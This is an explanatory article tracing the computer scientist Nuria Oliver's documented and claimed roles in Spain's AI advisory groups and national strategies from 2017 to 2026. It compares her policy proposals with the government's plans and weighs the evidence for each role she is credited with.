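# Nuria Oliver's role in Spain's national AI strategy and advisory bodies

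## Who Nuria Oliver is and how she came to advise Spanish governments

Nuria Oliver is a Spanish computer scientist from Alicante who builds statistical models of human behaviour from data, much of it from mobile phones. She co-founded and directs ELLIS Alicante, a private non-profit foundation for AI research. Since 2017 she has advised Spain's central government and the regional government of Valencia on artificial intelligence. Spanish AI policy in those years came from a series of easily confused expert groups, councils and strategies under several ministries. Official documents confirm some of her roles, but the only evidence for others is her own account or her institute's.

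Oliver trained as a telecommunications engineer in Madrid and earned her doctorate at the MIT Media Lab in 2000, with a thesis on modelling how people behave and interact. She spent seven years at Microsoft Research in the United States, then over eight at Telefónica's research arm in Barcelona, where she was the first woman to be scientific director. From 2017 to 2019 she was Vodafone's first global director of research in data science. This outline is based on *Nuria Oliver*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs Canada's national AI strategy. Oliver is deputy chair of its international scientific advisory committee.

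Oliver's work at two telephone companies, Telefónica and Vodafone, matters most to her later advisory work. A mobile network's records show roughly where millions of handsets are and when they move, and in aggregated, anonymised form they can help answer questions that governments ask. In *Hacia una inteligencia artificial por y para la sociedad*, the lecture that opened the Catalan university year, Oliver (2019) described a research area she had set up first at Telefónica and then at Vodafone. She called it data science and AI for social good, and it covered subjects including public health, disaster response and migration. She pursued the same work as chief data scientist of Data-Pop Alliance, a non-governmental organisation. By 2017 she had worked with personal data in industry and argued publicly about how to use it, and the digital ministry was looking for people who could write about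 both.

### The 2017 expert group

On 14 November 2017 José María Lassalle, Spain's secretary of state for the information society and the digital agenda, presented a "Grupo de Sabios" (group of sages) on AI and big data. Lassalle served in Mariano Rajoy's conservative government, at the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda. According to the ministry's press release for the launch, *Constituido el Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data* (2017), the group would examine the social, legal and ethical implications of AI and big data in companies, public administration and society at large.

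The group had nine members. The Ministerio de Energía, Turismo y Agenda Digital published their biographies, including the posts they held at the time, in *Integrantes del Grupo de Sabios sobre Inteligencia Artificial y Big Data*.

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Elena Alfaro | Global head of data and open innovation at the bank BBVA |
| Elena Gil | Global director of big data for business clients at Telefónica |
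| Asunción Gómez | Vice-rector for research at the Technical University of Madrid |
| Lorena Jaume-Palasí | Executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions |
| Miguel Luengo-Oroz | Chief data scientist of UN Global Pulse, the UN's big-data initiative |
| Nuria Oliver | Director of data science research at Vodafone; chief data scientist at Data-Pop Alliance |
| Andrés Pedreño | Economist and former rector of the University of Alicante |
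| Javier Plaza | Professor of civil law at the University of Valencia |
| Eduardo Vázquez de Castro | Civil lawyer; vice-rector of the Menéndez Pelayo International University |

The ministry described the nine as recognised experts and did not explain how it had chosen them. Three of them, including Oliver, held senior data posts at large companies.

The group had six months to write a white paper on AI, including an assessment of the growing use of data in public administrations and companies. The government would then use the recommendations to promote an ethical code for public administrations' use of data and a code of good practice for companies' use of AI and data. This work was part of a wider digital strategy for 2025, which the government was still drafting and had recently put out to public consultation. The release mentions no budget and no power beyond making recommendations.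 The white paper was not a national AI strategy, although Oliver later spoke of the two almost as if they were the same.

### What became of the white paper

The six months from the launch ended in mid-May 2018. On 1 June parliament removed Rajoy in a vote of no confidence, and Pedro Sánchez formed a Socialist government.

In December 2018, on the eve of her entry into Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering, Oliver told the news agency EFE that the change of government had delayed the white paper. elDiario.es published the interview as *Nuria Oliver desea contribuir a una Academia que inspire a futuras ingenieras* (2018). She said the work had been well on course, with publication planned for 31 July. Asked whether the paper would ever come out, she answered "¡Ojalá!" (roughly, "if only"). The planned date was some ten weeks after the end of the ministry's six months, so either the timetable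 had already slipped under Rajoy or the six months covered only the drafting.

Oliver cared less about publishing the document than about whether people would read it and its recommendations would make a difference. If the delay meant that the new government would commit to acting on them, she welcomed it. But most neighbouring countries had published AI strategies or were doing so, and she thought Spain should not fall much further behind.

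A draft existed by then. PCUV's *Presentation of the ebook 'Big Data and Artificial Intelligence'* (2018), an event notice from the University of Valencia's science park, mentions calls to publish the draft white paper and names Pedreño and Plaza as members of its expert committee. In her September 2019 lecture, Oliver again blamed the change of government, this time for the "state strategy" not having come out.

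No published white paper has been found, nor either of the two codes, nor any formal act dissolving the group, which probably just lapsed. Meanwhile, from late 2018, the new government's science ministry prepared a separate research strategy with its own experts. Asunción Gómez, one of the nine from 2017, spoke at its presentation (Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades, 2019). Without the group's unpublished draft, it is impossible to tell whether its ideas passed into that strategy or any later one.

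### The claim that she was its spokesperson

Some online biographies describe Oliver as the spokesperson of a high-level committee advising the Spanish government on AI and big data, almost certainly this group. The claim dates to at least the 2019 lecture, where she called herself "miembro portavoz" (spokesperson member) of the nine-member group.

The claim that Oliver was the group's spokesperson rests on her own statement in a lecture. The ministry's papers confirm only that she was a member. The press release and the biographies list the members alphabetically and give none of them a title within the group, and the elDiario.es interview introduces her simply as a member. She may still be right, because the ministry wrote its papers for the launch and the group could have picked a spokesperson afterwards. She also spoke about the white paper in the press. However, the lecture is a little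 inaccurate on dates. Just after the claim, Oliver dates the science ministry's research strategy to June 2019, but the ministry had presented it in March.

The lecture is better evidence of what she wanted from the government. She asked for a multi-year national strategy backed by a cross-party pact, with a body inside the government to drive it across ministries. It would have six strands: technology, law, ethics, education, social uses (chiefly in public services), and the economy and jobs. She suggested spending 250 million euros a year for five to seven years, and pointed to commitments of 500 million a year in Germany and France and 100 million in Finland. Arteaga and Ortega (2019), in *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial*, a paper for the Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano, had proposed a similar amount, about 200 million a year in public and private money combined,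 within three to five years. Like Oliver, they wanted political leadership from the top, through the prime minister's office and a high commissioner or similar figure.

Her ethical programme, FATEN, stands for fairness; autonomy, accountability and the augmentation of human intelligence; trust and transparency; education, beneficence and equality; and non-maleficence, the duty to minimise harm. She drew practical demands from these principles, for instance that people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot and that schools should teach computational thinking from the first year of primary.

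### ELLIS Alicante and the Valencian government

Oliver had helped to found the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research centres, and in 2019 she also won a bid for Alicante to host one of its units. Most ELLIS units grew out of existing institutions, but the Alicante unit is a new foundation and, by its own description, the only one that started from scratch. It studies AI that understands people, AI that interacts with them and AI that they can trust.

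The foundation is legally private, but public money helped create it. ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver recibe el Premio Nacional de Investigación Julio Rey Pastor 2025* (2026), a press release about her national research prize from the science ministry, credits the foundation's creation to the backing and funding of the regional government, the Generalitat Valenciana. It also lists other public and private funders, of which the Banco Sabadell Foundation and Intel are the most prominent, but gives no amounts.

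On 4 February 2020, Oliver attended the presentation of the Valencian AI strategy in Castellón with the region's president, Ximo Puig. ABC's *Alcón destaca el potencial de la UJI para convertirse en "hub tecnológico"* (2020) described her as an AI expert and director of the ELLIS centre, and mentioned no government post. In March, as the pandemic reached Spain, the regional government appointed her commissioner to the president for AI strategy and for data science against COVID-19. She held the post until March 2022.

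Most of her known work in the post concerned the pandemic. According to ISPOR's *Nuria Oliver, PhD*, a speaker's biography from a health economics society, she led more than 20 scientists who modelled how people moved and how the virus spread, to answer policy questions. During the lockdown the team tracked how far people travelled each day and how well they followed the stay-at-home order. This was the same kind of research as her telephone-company work, now done for a government. The team also ran an anonymous online survey, which had drawn over 200,000 answers when ISPOR wrote the biography and later passed 700,000. In April 2021 Puig announced plans for a permanent data science observatory to collect information on COVID-19 and its aftermath, according to Castellón Información (2021).

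Her work on the "AI strategy" half of her title is harder to establish. The Consell Valencià de Cultura, the region's advisory council on culture, dates the Valencian strategy to 2019, before her appointment, and attributes it to the regional government. As commissioner she helped the council's science committee study the document, which does not show that she wrote it.

Oliver's post was regional, although A+ Alliance's *Advisory Board Member Nuria Oliver is newly appointed high commissioner* calls her "high commissioner for artificial intelligence", which sounds like the national office the Elcano paper had asked for. The nearest national equivalent went to Carme Artigas, whom the central government put in charge of a new secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI in January 2020, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's *The Government strengthens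 the area of digital transformation* (2020). The Valencian AI strategy, ready by early 2020, was also separate from the national one, which came out that December from Artigas's ministry. Oliver's role as Valencian commissioner gave her no authority over the national strategy.

Her later work outside Spain includes chairing the transparency group for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI models, according to *Currículum Nuria Oliver*, a CV on the website of Fundación Banco Sabadell, one of her institute's funders. The code helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. Since February 2024, she has also represented Spain on the expert panel for the international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as de Miguel (2024) announced in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*.

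### The national strategies and bodies by date

Responsibility for AI in the central government moved from one ministry to another, and the ministries themselves changed names.

- November 2017: the expert group on AI and big data, under the Ministry of Energy, Tourism and Digital Agenda.
- March 2019: the Spanish R&D&I (research, development and innovation) Strategy in Artificial Intelligence, from the science ministry. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades (2019) shares the credit for it with the GTIA, a working group of experts and officials. A broader national strategy was to follow, with eleven ministries taking part, as ESMARTCITY (2019) reported that month.
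- July 2020: the AI Advisory Council, an unpaid body of experts under the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation. Newsbook (2022) traces it to a ministerial order of that month.
- December 2020: the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, or ENIA, from the same ministry.
- August 2023: the statute of AESIA, the agency in A Coruña that supervises AI. It started work in June 2024, according to ESMARTCITY (2024), and by April 2026 the secretary of state responsible for digital policy chaired it, as La Moncloa (2026) shows.
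- June 2024: the International Advisory Council on AI, which the digital transformation ministry created by an order in the official gazette, BOE (2024). It is separate from the council of 2020. It had eleven members when it met for the second time in May 2025, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025).

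## The 2019 research strategy and what can be traced to Oliver

While the 2017 expert group's white paper was still unpublished, another ministry and a mostly different group of experts wrote a strategy for AI research, which came out in March 2019. No document found so far supports the occasional claim that Oliver contributed to it. In September 2019 she set out her own programme, which overlaps with the strategy in many places.

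### How the science ministry wrote it

The science ministry set up the GTIA in November 2018 to produce a draft. Rafael Rodrigo, the ministry's secretary-general for science policy coordination, chaired the group. Ramón López de Mántaras, director of the AI research institute at CSIC, Spain's national research council, led the experts. The English edition of the resulting *Spanish RDI Strategy in Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities, 2019) lists sixteen contributors. Five were ministry officials, and the other eleven came from universities, public research centres, the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence and Tecnalia, a Basque technology centre. In his prologue, the science minister, Pedro Duque, described the group as experts in the different AI technologies, whereas the 2017 group had been more mixed.

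The experts first worked out a structure and preliminary priorities and recommendations. The ministry then wrote the strategy, with contributions from the Advisory Council on Science, Technology and Innovation, a statutory body that represents researchers, employers and unions. The ministry also consulted the office in charge of the UN's 2030 Agenda for sustainable development.

The ministry always intended a broader national strategy to follow the research strategy. On 28 December 2018, while the GTIA was still working, a cabinet committee created an interministerial group to write it during the first half of 2019. Duque called the research strategy the "embryo" of that later document.

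Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez closed the presentation in Granada on 4 March 2019. In his speech, given in full in the Presidencia del Gobierno's *Intervención del presidente en la clausura de las jornadas* (2019), he called the strategy the first of many steps. With an election eight weeks away, he said that if he stayed in office he would again propose to parliament a budget with 8% more for research and innovation.

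### Six priorities and seven recommendations

The priorities cover research and innovation, which the science ministry could pursue through its own plans:

1. Organisation: map Spain's AI capabilities, link research groups in a network that would grow into a network of centres of excellence, and choose indicators to measure results.
2. Strategic areas: public administration, education, cities and health on the social side; industry, natural resources and energy, security, and tourism and culture on the economic side.
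3. Knowledge transfer: build a platform where universities and small companies can try out their work before selling it, and support industrial doctorates and public purchasing of new technology.
4. Training: teach AI across disciplines and throughout working life.
5. Data and infrastructure: open up the data from publicly funded research and make fuller use of Spain's supercomputers.
6. Ethics: study the ethics of AI as part of research.

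The ministry's recommendations needed the involvement of other ministries. It wanted the government to launch a national AI strategy, use AI to meet the 2030 Agenda goals, bring AI into companies and society, attract and keep talent, make better use of public data, reform education, and ensure that AI is used ethically in every field.

The strategy has no budget of its own. The ministry planned to pay for it through existing research programmes. To estimate what these already spent on AI, it searched their records for keywords and found 457 awards worth almost €114 million in grants and loans, under national plans going back to 2013. Spanish participants had won another €79 million from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme.

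Three of the proposals concern new institutions or rules, which the ministry described in very different levels of detail. It said least about the Spanish AI observatory, writing only that it "may" evaluate and monitor the national strategy, with members from the interministerial group and from other public and private organisations. The ministry gave it no staff, money or powers. The observatory would have checked whether policy worked and would not have supervised AI systems.

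The proposal for a National Data Institute is much more detailed. The ministry worried that people would use open public data that nobody had certified as correct or up to date. The institute would therefore plan and set rules for data from national, regional and local government. It would write and regularly update a National Data Plan, set standards in line with EU law, advise public bodies on what AI could learn from their data, and train their employees. It would also open channels through which private companies "can or must" share some of their data with the administration. That wording leaves open whether sharing would be compulsory, which is the most contentious question.

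The ministry required AI systems under the strategy to avoid gender, racial and other bias. It wanted the Spanish Committee on Research Ethics, an independent consultative body, to lead the analysis of ethical questions in state-funded research. It also proposed that several ministries jointly write a code of ethics for AI. The committee can advise researchers but cannot penalise them, and the strategy specifies no consequences for breaking the code. The 2017 group was already meant to produce, among other things, an ethical code for public bodies' use of data.

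### The evidence on Oliver's part in it

Oliver's name does not appear in the English edition. The Spanish original, the Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades' *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), does not name her in its authorship note, acknowledgements or list of contributors. Rodrigo's acknowledgements include people who only commented on the text: an official from the 2030 Agenda office, three from the secretariat of state for digital policy, and the president of the science advisory council.

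The press release on the launch, *Presentado el proyecto de Estrategia Española para la Inteligencia Artificial en I+D+I* (2019), from the Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades, does not mention Oliver. It names six participants besides Sánchez and Duque, among them López de Mántaras and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Sánchez did not mention her in his speech either.

Her own statements from 2019 are stronger evidence, because she had good reason to mention a part in the strategy if she had one. In her September lecture, Oliver listed her roles in AI policy, including even her place as a reserve member of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Right after describing her part in the 2017 group, she mentioned that the research strategy had come out but did not suggest that she had worked on it. She did the same a few months later in an article for the magazine of Spain's professional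 association of telecommunications engineers, COIT (2019). Both times she misdated the strategy to June, which would be a surprising mistake for a contributor. By contrast, TECNALIA (2019) announced its researcher Javier del Ser's place in the working group the day after the Granada event.

Fundación Banco Sabadell's *CV* (2025) does not list the research strategy among Oliver's roles. This is weak evidence that she had no role in it, because the CV also omits the 2017 expert group and her Valencian post, both of which are well documented.

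Oliver may be credited with a role in the 2019 strategy because of loose wording in biographies. SPRI, the Basque government's business development agency, describes her as an adviser on AI to the Spanish government, without saying which body she advised or when. That description fits her role in the 2017 group, but a reader who knows that the government published an AI strategy in 2019 could easily assume she advised on that too.

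Asunción Gómez is the one personal link between the 2017 group and the GTIA. Esmartcity.es (2017) lists her and Oliver among the group's nine experts, and she is the only one of the nine among the strategy's contributors. She could have brought in ideas from the white paper, including some of Oliver's, or someone at the ministry could have asked Oliver's opinion informally. No document shows either, so on present evidence Oliver did not contribute to the 2019 research strategy.

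### What Oliver asked for that September

Oliver gave the lecture at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona on 6 September 2019, six months after the Granada event. Much of it concerns decisions that people used to make and algorithms increasingly make for them, such as who gets a job, a loan or a medical treatment. She saw a real case for the change, since human decisions suffer from corruption, conflicts of interest and cognitive bias. But algorithms have faults of their own, and FATEN, her set of principles, is a list of conditions for using them well:

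- Fairness. An algorithm can discriminate because its data are biased, because of how it works, or because someone uses it in the wrong setting.
- Autonomy, accountability and augmentation. Computers can model people's wishes and personalities well enough to influence them without their noticing, and Oliver thought recent votes in the United States and Britain had shown this. Systems should leave people free to choose, someone should clearly answer for the results, and AI should add to human intelligence rather than replace it.
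- Trust and transparency. People trust a system that is competent, stays competent over time and is honest. Models can be opaque because their owners keep them secret, because users lack the knowledge to follow them, or because methods such as deep learning are extremely complex.
- Education, beneficence and equality. Oliver argued that new technology counts as progress only if it improves life for people, other living beings and the planet. She also worried that a few American and Chinese companies held much of the world's data on human behaviour.
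- Non-maleficence. Developers should be cautious, make systems secure and reproducible, and protect privacy.

Oliver proposed looking for new ways to own, manage and regulate data in response to its concentration. She cited the EU's data protection law as a start, but thought ownership was hard to define for something intangible that anyone can copy endlessly at almost no cost.

She wanted the government to adopt a national strategy urgently, with the six strands and the cross-party pact already described. Much of it concerned education. She asked for a compulsory core subject in computational thinking, more attention to creativity and to social and emotional skills, retraining for people whose jobs AI would change, and courses for politicians and civil servants. She cited Britain's Office for AI as an example of a body that worked across government.

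Her budget figure was €250 million a year in the lecture but €150 million in the article in COIT's magazine. In a footnote to the article, she reasons that France's economy is about twice the size of Spain's, so half of France's commitment would be reasonable. The article's main text puts that commitment at €300 million a year, but the footnote, like the lecture, puts it at €500 million, so she had probably changed the French figure in the text and missed the footnote. She based both budget figures on France's commitment and did not estimate the cost of what Spain needed.

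### How her programme compares with the strategy

| Subject | Research strategy, March 2019 | Oliver, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | An interministerial group should write one | Urgent, and with a cross-party pact behind it |
| Money | Existing research programmes | €250 million a year for five to seven years |
| Coordination | The interministerial group, perhaps with an observatory to monitor results | A body inside the government to drive the work |
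| Data | A National Data Institute, mainly for public data | New models of ownership and regulation, with private data the main worry |
| Schools | New curricula from primary school on | Computational thinking as a core subject from the first year of primary |
| Ethics | No bias, a leading role for the research ethics committee, a code of ethics | The FATEN principles |
| Research system | Capability map, networks of centres, knowledge transfer | Investment in talent and scientific excellence, without detail |

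The two have much in common. Both call for AI in public services, link it to the UN goals, and call for more women in the field. They warn against biased and opaque algorithms and against the manipulation of behaviour. Both even say that schools should teach social and emotional skills alongside computational ones.

None of this is evidence that Oliver contributed to the strategy. The Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities had reviewed other countries' AI strategies and found the same themes in most of them, including public services, digital skills from an early age and ethics. Oliver knew those strategies too, and she and the GTIA both drew on the European Commission's work. She gave her lecture six months after the strategy came out, so if either influenced the other, the strategy more likely influenced the lecture.

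Oliver went further than the ministry on money and political backing, and was more specific about what people affected by AI systems are owed. The ministry recommended chatbots as a first point of contact between citizens and public offices because they shorten waiting times. It endorsed the Barcelona Declaration, a 2017 manifesto calling for AI applications to be "identifiable", but did not explain the word. Oliver said explicitly that people should know when they are talking to a machine. She also asked who is responsible for an algorithm's decision, while the ministry said little more than that AI should be "accountable".

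Oliver says much less about institutions in her lecture. She does not mention a data institute, an observatory or a role for the research ethics committee, and she does not explain how research centres should work together or pass their results to companies. She also leaves out policing and security, which have their own section in the strategy. There, the ministry hoped that AI would analyse security camera footage in real time and help predict people's behaviour, provided it respected the ethical issues. Her principles of autonomy and privacy are directly relevant to such systems, but she does not apply them to the police.

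The research strategy had at least one early result, a map of Spain's AI capabilities that the science ministry published in October 2019 (datos.gob.es, *Published the map of capacities on technologies of Artificial Intelligence of Spain*, 2019). The national strategy that both Oliver and the ministry wanted missed its mid-2019 deadline. That October, a caretaker government still intended to present it before the end of the year, according to esmartcity.es (2019), but a different ministry published it in December 2020.

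## The AI Advisory Council and the 2020 national strategy

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, led by Nadia Calviño, finally published a national strategy in December 2020. Calviño had set up the AI Advisory Council five months earlier, when the text was nearly finished. No document found so far confirms that Oliver was a member, though she was an obvious candidate. Her opinions on AI policy in these years are easier to trace, and the same ministry published a book by her.

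### What the council was for

Calviño signed the founding order on 8 July 2020. Under its terms, set out in BOE's *Orden ETD/670/2020* (2020), the council had three functions:

- to advise the ministry on proposing and carrying out the government's AI policy, using the best international practice and academic knowledge;
- to assess comments on ENIA and make proposals of its own, so that the government could approve new versions;
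- to advise on evaluating the impact of AI on industry, public administration and society.

The minister chaired the council, and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, then Carme Artigas, was vice-chair. The minister also appointed the other members, 10 to 20 experts who served unpaid for renewable two-year terms. When appointed, they could not be working for the ministry or have a contract with it. The full council had to meet at least once in each half of the year. The minister could also create temporary working groups to study particular questions. Neither their reports nor the council's were binding.

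Calviño promised the experts complete autonomy, and one rule protected it by letting only the full council decide that a member was no longer independent enough to stay. But Calviño, who received the council's advice, also decided when it met, whether it had working groups and who led them. An official from her ministry drew up the agenda and kept the minutes. The order did not oblige the ministry to publish the council's reports or to explain why it had ignored one.

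### Whether Oliver was a member

The government announced the council on 20 July, according to DataGuidance's *Spain* (2020), two days before the order appeared in the official gazette. It had 18 experts, according to the Technical University of Catalonia's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020), which names only Torras, a mathematician who works on robots. A day after the announcement, Universidad de Granada's *El catedrático de la UGR Francisco Herrera formará parte del Consejo Asesor* (2020) named Herrera as another member. Biographies that Gobierno de España (2026) published for a later committee identify two more. Asunción Gómez, who had also been in the 2017 expert group and worked on the 2019 research strategy, dates her membership from 2020. Amparo Alonso Betanzos, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, gives no starting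 date, so she may have joined later.

That leaves at least 14 of the original 18 unnamed. No official list of them has been found, and none of these announcements or biographies mentions Oliver. Her 2025 CV, on the website of Fundación Banco Sabadell, also omits the council, but it leaves out other documented roles, so the omission is only weak evidence that she was not a member. If she was a member, the dates of her membership are unknown.

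Her post as Valencian commissioner would not have excluded her from the council, since the rules concerned only work for Calviño's ministry. However, that ministry published her book in 2020, and a publishing contract still in force that July might have excluded her. It is not known whether there was such a contract or when it ended.

### What the council could still change in ENIA

In the order, the ministry described the drafting of ENIA as "very advanced". Creating the council was already one of the strategy's main actions.

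Some of the strategy's wording was also already in the order, where the ministry wrote that Spain started from a favourable position and that AI could transform the country because it reaches every sector and grows quickly. Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, a summary of the finished strategy, repeats both passages almost word for word. One difference is that the summary adds "environmental" to the order's description of AI's potential as technological, economic and social. That addition could have come from the council or from someone outside it.

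The council had less than five months before the strategy came out, and the rules guaranteed only one full meeting in that time. UPC still expected the council's members to help finish the strategy as well as carry it out. They could probably still have corrected passages, changed priorities or argued for a stronger section on ethics, but replacing the plan's structure so late would have been much harder.

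The government presented ENIA with 30 measures and €600 million of public money for 2021 to 2023. The measures fall under six axes:

1. Scientific research, technological development and innovation.
2. Digital skills, and keeping and attracting talent.
3. Data platforms and technological infrastructure, including supercomputing.
4. AI in companies and their supply chains.
5. AI in public administration and in national missions.
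6. An ethical and legal framework.

The sixth axis was closest to the council's remit. It included a national quality seal for AI, observatories to study the social impact of algorithms, and a Charter of Digital Rights. The council was to be part of a national system for governing the ethics of AI. The order also gave the council subjects that cut across the axes, such as discrimination, fair access to the technology, and the effects of AI on work.

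The council's best opportunity to influence strategy may have come later, since its second function concerned future versions of ENIA. The government approved another strategy in May 2024, when at least some of the council's members were apparently still in place. Any influence they had on it is as hard to establish as their effect on the first strategy.

Showing that the council changed ENIA would require a draft from before July 2020, the council's minutes or reports, or a member's account of a particular change. The universities' announcements and the members' biographies describe no such change. Even if Oliver belonged to the council, her influence through it cannot be measured.

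### Her book and her proposals

In 2020, the year of the national strategy, the ministry's technology observatory, ONTSI, published Oliver's *Inteligencia artificial, naturalmente*, a manual on how people and machines can live together. This gave her ideas an official platform but did not make them ministry policy.

According to the organisers, much of what Oliver said in a talk in Madrid in April 2023 can also be found in the book. Their write-up, in Fundación Banco Santander's *Inteligencia Artificial & Pensamiento Crítico*, combines her remarks with those of the other guests, who included Andrés Pedreño from the 2017 group and Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, the lawyer who had coordinated the Charter of Digital Rights. It quotes Oliver directly only once, as saying that society is not prepared to contribute to the challenges it faces or to understand them.

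The account's proposed remedy is to teach computational thinking, which it divides into algorithmic thinking, programming, data analysis, and knowledge of networks and hardware. Besides producing more programmers, this should help young people make better decisions about using social networks, because they would know how the networks and their algorithms work. The account cites Unicef's finding that one in three Spanish adolescents used social networks in a problematic way.

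The other main concern is dependence. Europe is described as weak and vulnerable next to North America and China in AI research and use, with no technology giants, start-ups that struggle to grow, and no solid digital strategy. Part of the danger is that whoever holds the data can use it to manipulate people's behaviour, a concern Oliver had already raised in her 2019 lecture. There is also a section on AI's energy use, which hardly featured in that lecture's principles, and a call for "green AI" whose training does less environmental damage.

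The account is less convincing on regulation. Its criticism is that European rules generally focus on the technology rather than its uses. That was a doubtful description of the AI Act, then still a draft, because most of the Act's obligations depend on what a system is for. A program that sorts job applicants, for example, faces much stricter rules than a spam filter.

Oliver was more specific about talent in *Entrevista> Nuria Oliver*, an interview with the local newspaper group AQUÍ Medios de Comunicación from around the middle of 2022. Asked how Europe could catch up with the United States and China, she said it had to stop losing researchers and keep its best ones. She gave ELLIS Alicante as an example. The regional government had offered the minimum funding needed to bid for the unit, and the bid was the only Spanish one to succeed in the first round. She chose a non-profit foundation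 because it was the most flexible legal form for offering internationally competitive working conditions. By the time of the interview, the institute had four doctoral students who, she said, would not otherwise have come to Alicante.

ELLIS Alicante later managed to keep some of the researchers it trained. In its *Memoria de Actividad 2025*, Oliver reports that its first four doctoral students had graduated and that two had stayed on as postdoctoral researchers. These are tiny numbers for a national problem, and she was describing her own institute. She also has an interest in the policy she recommends, because ELLIS Alicante depends partly on public money and works with the University of Alicante on a chair funded under ENIA.

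### Her judgement of Spain's effort

Most of Oliver's criticism is of Europe as a whole, so it is not a verdict on ENIA. She assessed one large Spanish project directly and was mostly in favour of it.

In February 2024 Pedro Sánchez announced that Spain would build an open language model in Spanish and the country's other official languages. Oliver welcomed the plan in a comment for Science Media Centre España. Existing models, even multilingual ones, had learned mostly from English. Research suggested that they also relied on English internally, which could leave biases and unnatural phrases in what they wrote in other languages. Any institution could use and improve an open model. She thought having its own model would be strategically valuable for Spain, since companies and governments could apply such models in almost any sector.

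She listed six difficulties and considered two of them largely solved. She understood that Sánchez's announcement would cover the money, and the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona could supply the computing power. The project would still need enough lawfully obtained text, especially in the smaller languages, and specialists who were in demand worldwide. It would also have to keep the model up to date and deal with bias, privacy and security.

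The government built the model under the name ALIA, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center released the first versions in January 2025. By that summer Oliver was also working on the same problem at the European level, through her institute's part in ELLIOT, an EU-funded project to build open models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. ELLIS Alicante (2025) presented it as a step towards "sovereign" European AI, and Oliver called it an extraordinary opportunity. In June 2026 she argued for excellent research at a Brussels meeting of scientists and policymakers, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver presenta la visión de ELLIS Europa de investigación de excelencia* (2026).

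Her general view of AI had changed little. In *Una IA sostenible, equitativa y que ayude a alcanzar nuestro máximo potencial*, an article for Telefónica's foundation, Oliver (2025) argued that AI is neither more intelligent than people nor useful for everything, but can help people live better if society controls its risks. Her claims about AI's limits look weaker after a year in which AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, but her argument for controls does not depend on them.

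### The government's record

ENIA was worth €600 million over three years, or €200 million a year. In her 2019 lecture, Oliver had requested €250 million a year for five to seven years, a total of €1.25 billion to €1.75 billion. The AI Strategy of May 2024 added €1.5 billion to ENIA's funding, bringing the government's promised total to €2.1 billion, more than she had requested.

These figures are announced budgets, a poor guide to how much reached researchers. Much of the money also came from the EU's recovery fund, which ends in 2026, but Oliver had wanted a commitment that would outlast individual governments.

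The 2024 strategy addressed several of her concerns. It funded more supercomputing and ALIA, and included measures on talent, AI in companies and public services, and supervision. ELLIS Alicante (2024) reports that the digital minister, José Luis Escrivá, visited her institute less than a month before the strategy came out, and that she presented the institute's aims and results. The strategy was surely well advanced by then, so the visit is evidence of good relations but doesn't show that she influenced the strategy.

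The government was much more optimistic about talent than Oliver. In a progress report on ENIA, Gobierno de España (2023) stated that the strategy had made Spain a magnet for investment and international talent. It cited the neurotechnology centre Spain Neurotech and the construction of southern Europe's first quantum computer. Such projects may well attract researchers, but listing them doesn't show whether good researchers stay, which was Oliver's question.

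Spain's 2022 primary curriculum added computational thinking to mathematics and science lessons, but did not create the separate core subject Oliver had proposed.

The government increasingly shared her worry about dependence on a few foreign companies. In his foreword to Gobierno de España's *HispanIA 2040* (2025), a study of AI's long-term effects on the country, Sánchez called for AI that helps workers and strengthens democracy and the welfare state, instead of adding to the profits and power of a few international corporations. Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he announced a twelve-month plan, IA360, and argued that self-regulation does not work. The plan covered safety and governance, and was also meant to speed up the use of AI in Spanish companies, according to El Español's *Pedro Sánchez busca impulsar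 un nuevo contrato social para la IA* (2026). The government had announced €180 million to help companies adopt AI that August, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno reparte 180 millones para acelerar la implantación de la IA* (2026).

Others were less satisfied. El Español's *A Óscar López le "sobra ambición digital"* (2026) reported that López, Escrivá's successor, defended the government's record and treated an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, as practically secured for Spain. But the government was backing away from Sánchez's promise of a chip factory, and López did not explain exactly how it was using European funds. A new computing centre would reduce one kind of dependence, but without a chip industry Spain would still have to buy the processors abroad.

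In *España ante la inteligencia artificial*, Ros-Medina, Mayor-Balsas and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion between those of the government and its critics. They thought Spain could become an international model if it strengthened its institutions, encouraged public and private bodies to cooperate, and kept AI development in line with human rights.

### What became of the council

The AI Advisory Council seems to have become inactive between 2023 and 2025, although its members' biographies disagree on the dates. Herrera dates his membership from 2021 to 2023, although his university announced it in July 2020. Alonso Betanzos stayed until 2025, and Gómez still described herself as a member in 2026, though she may not have updated her entry. No order abolishing the council has been found.

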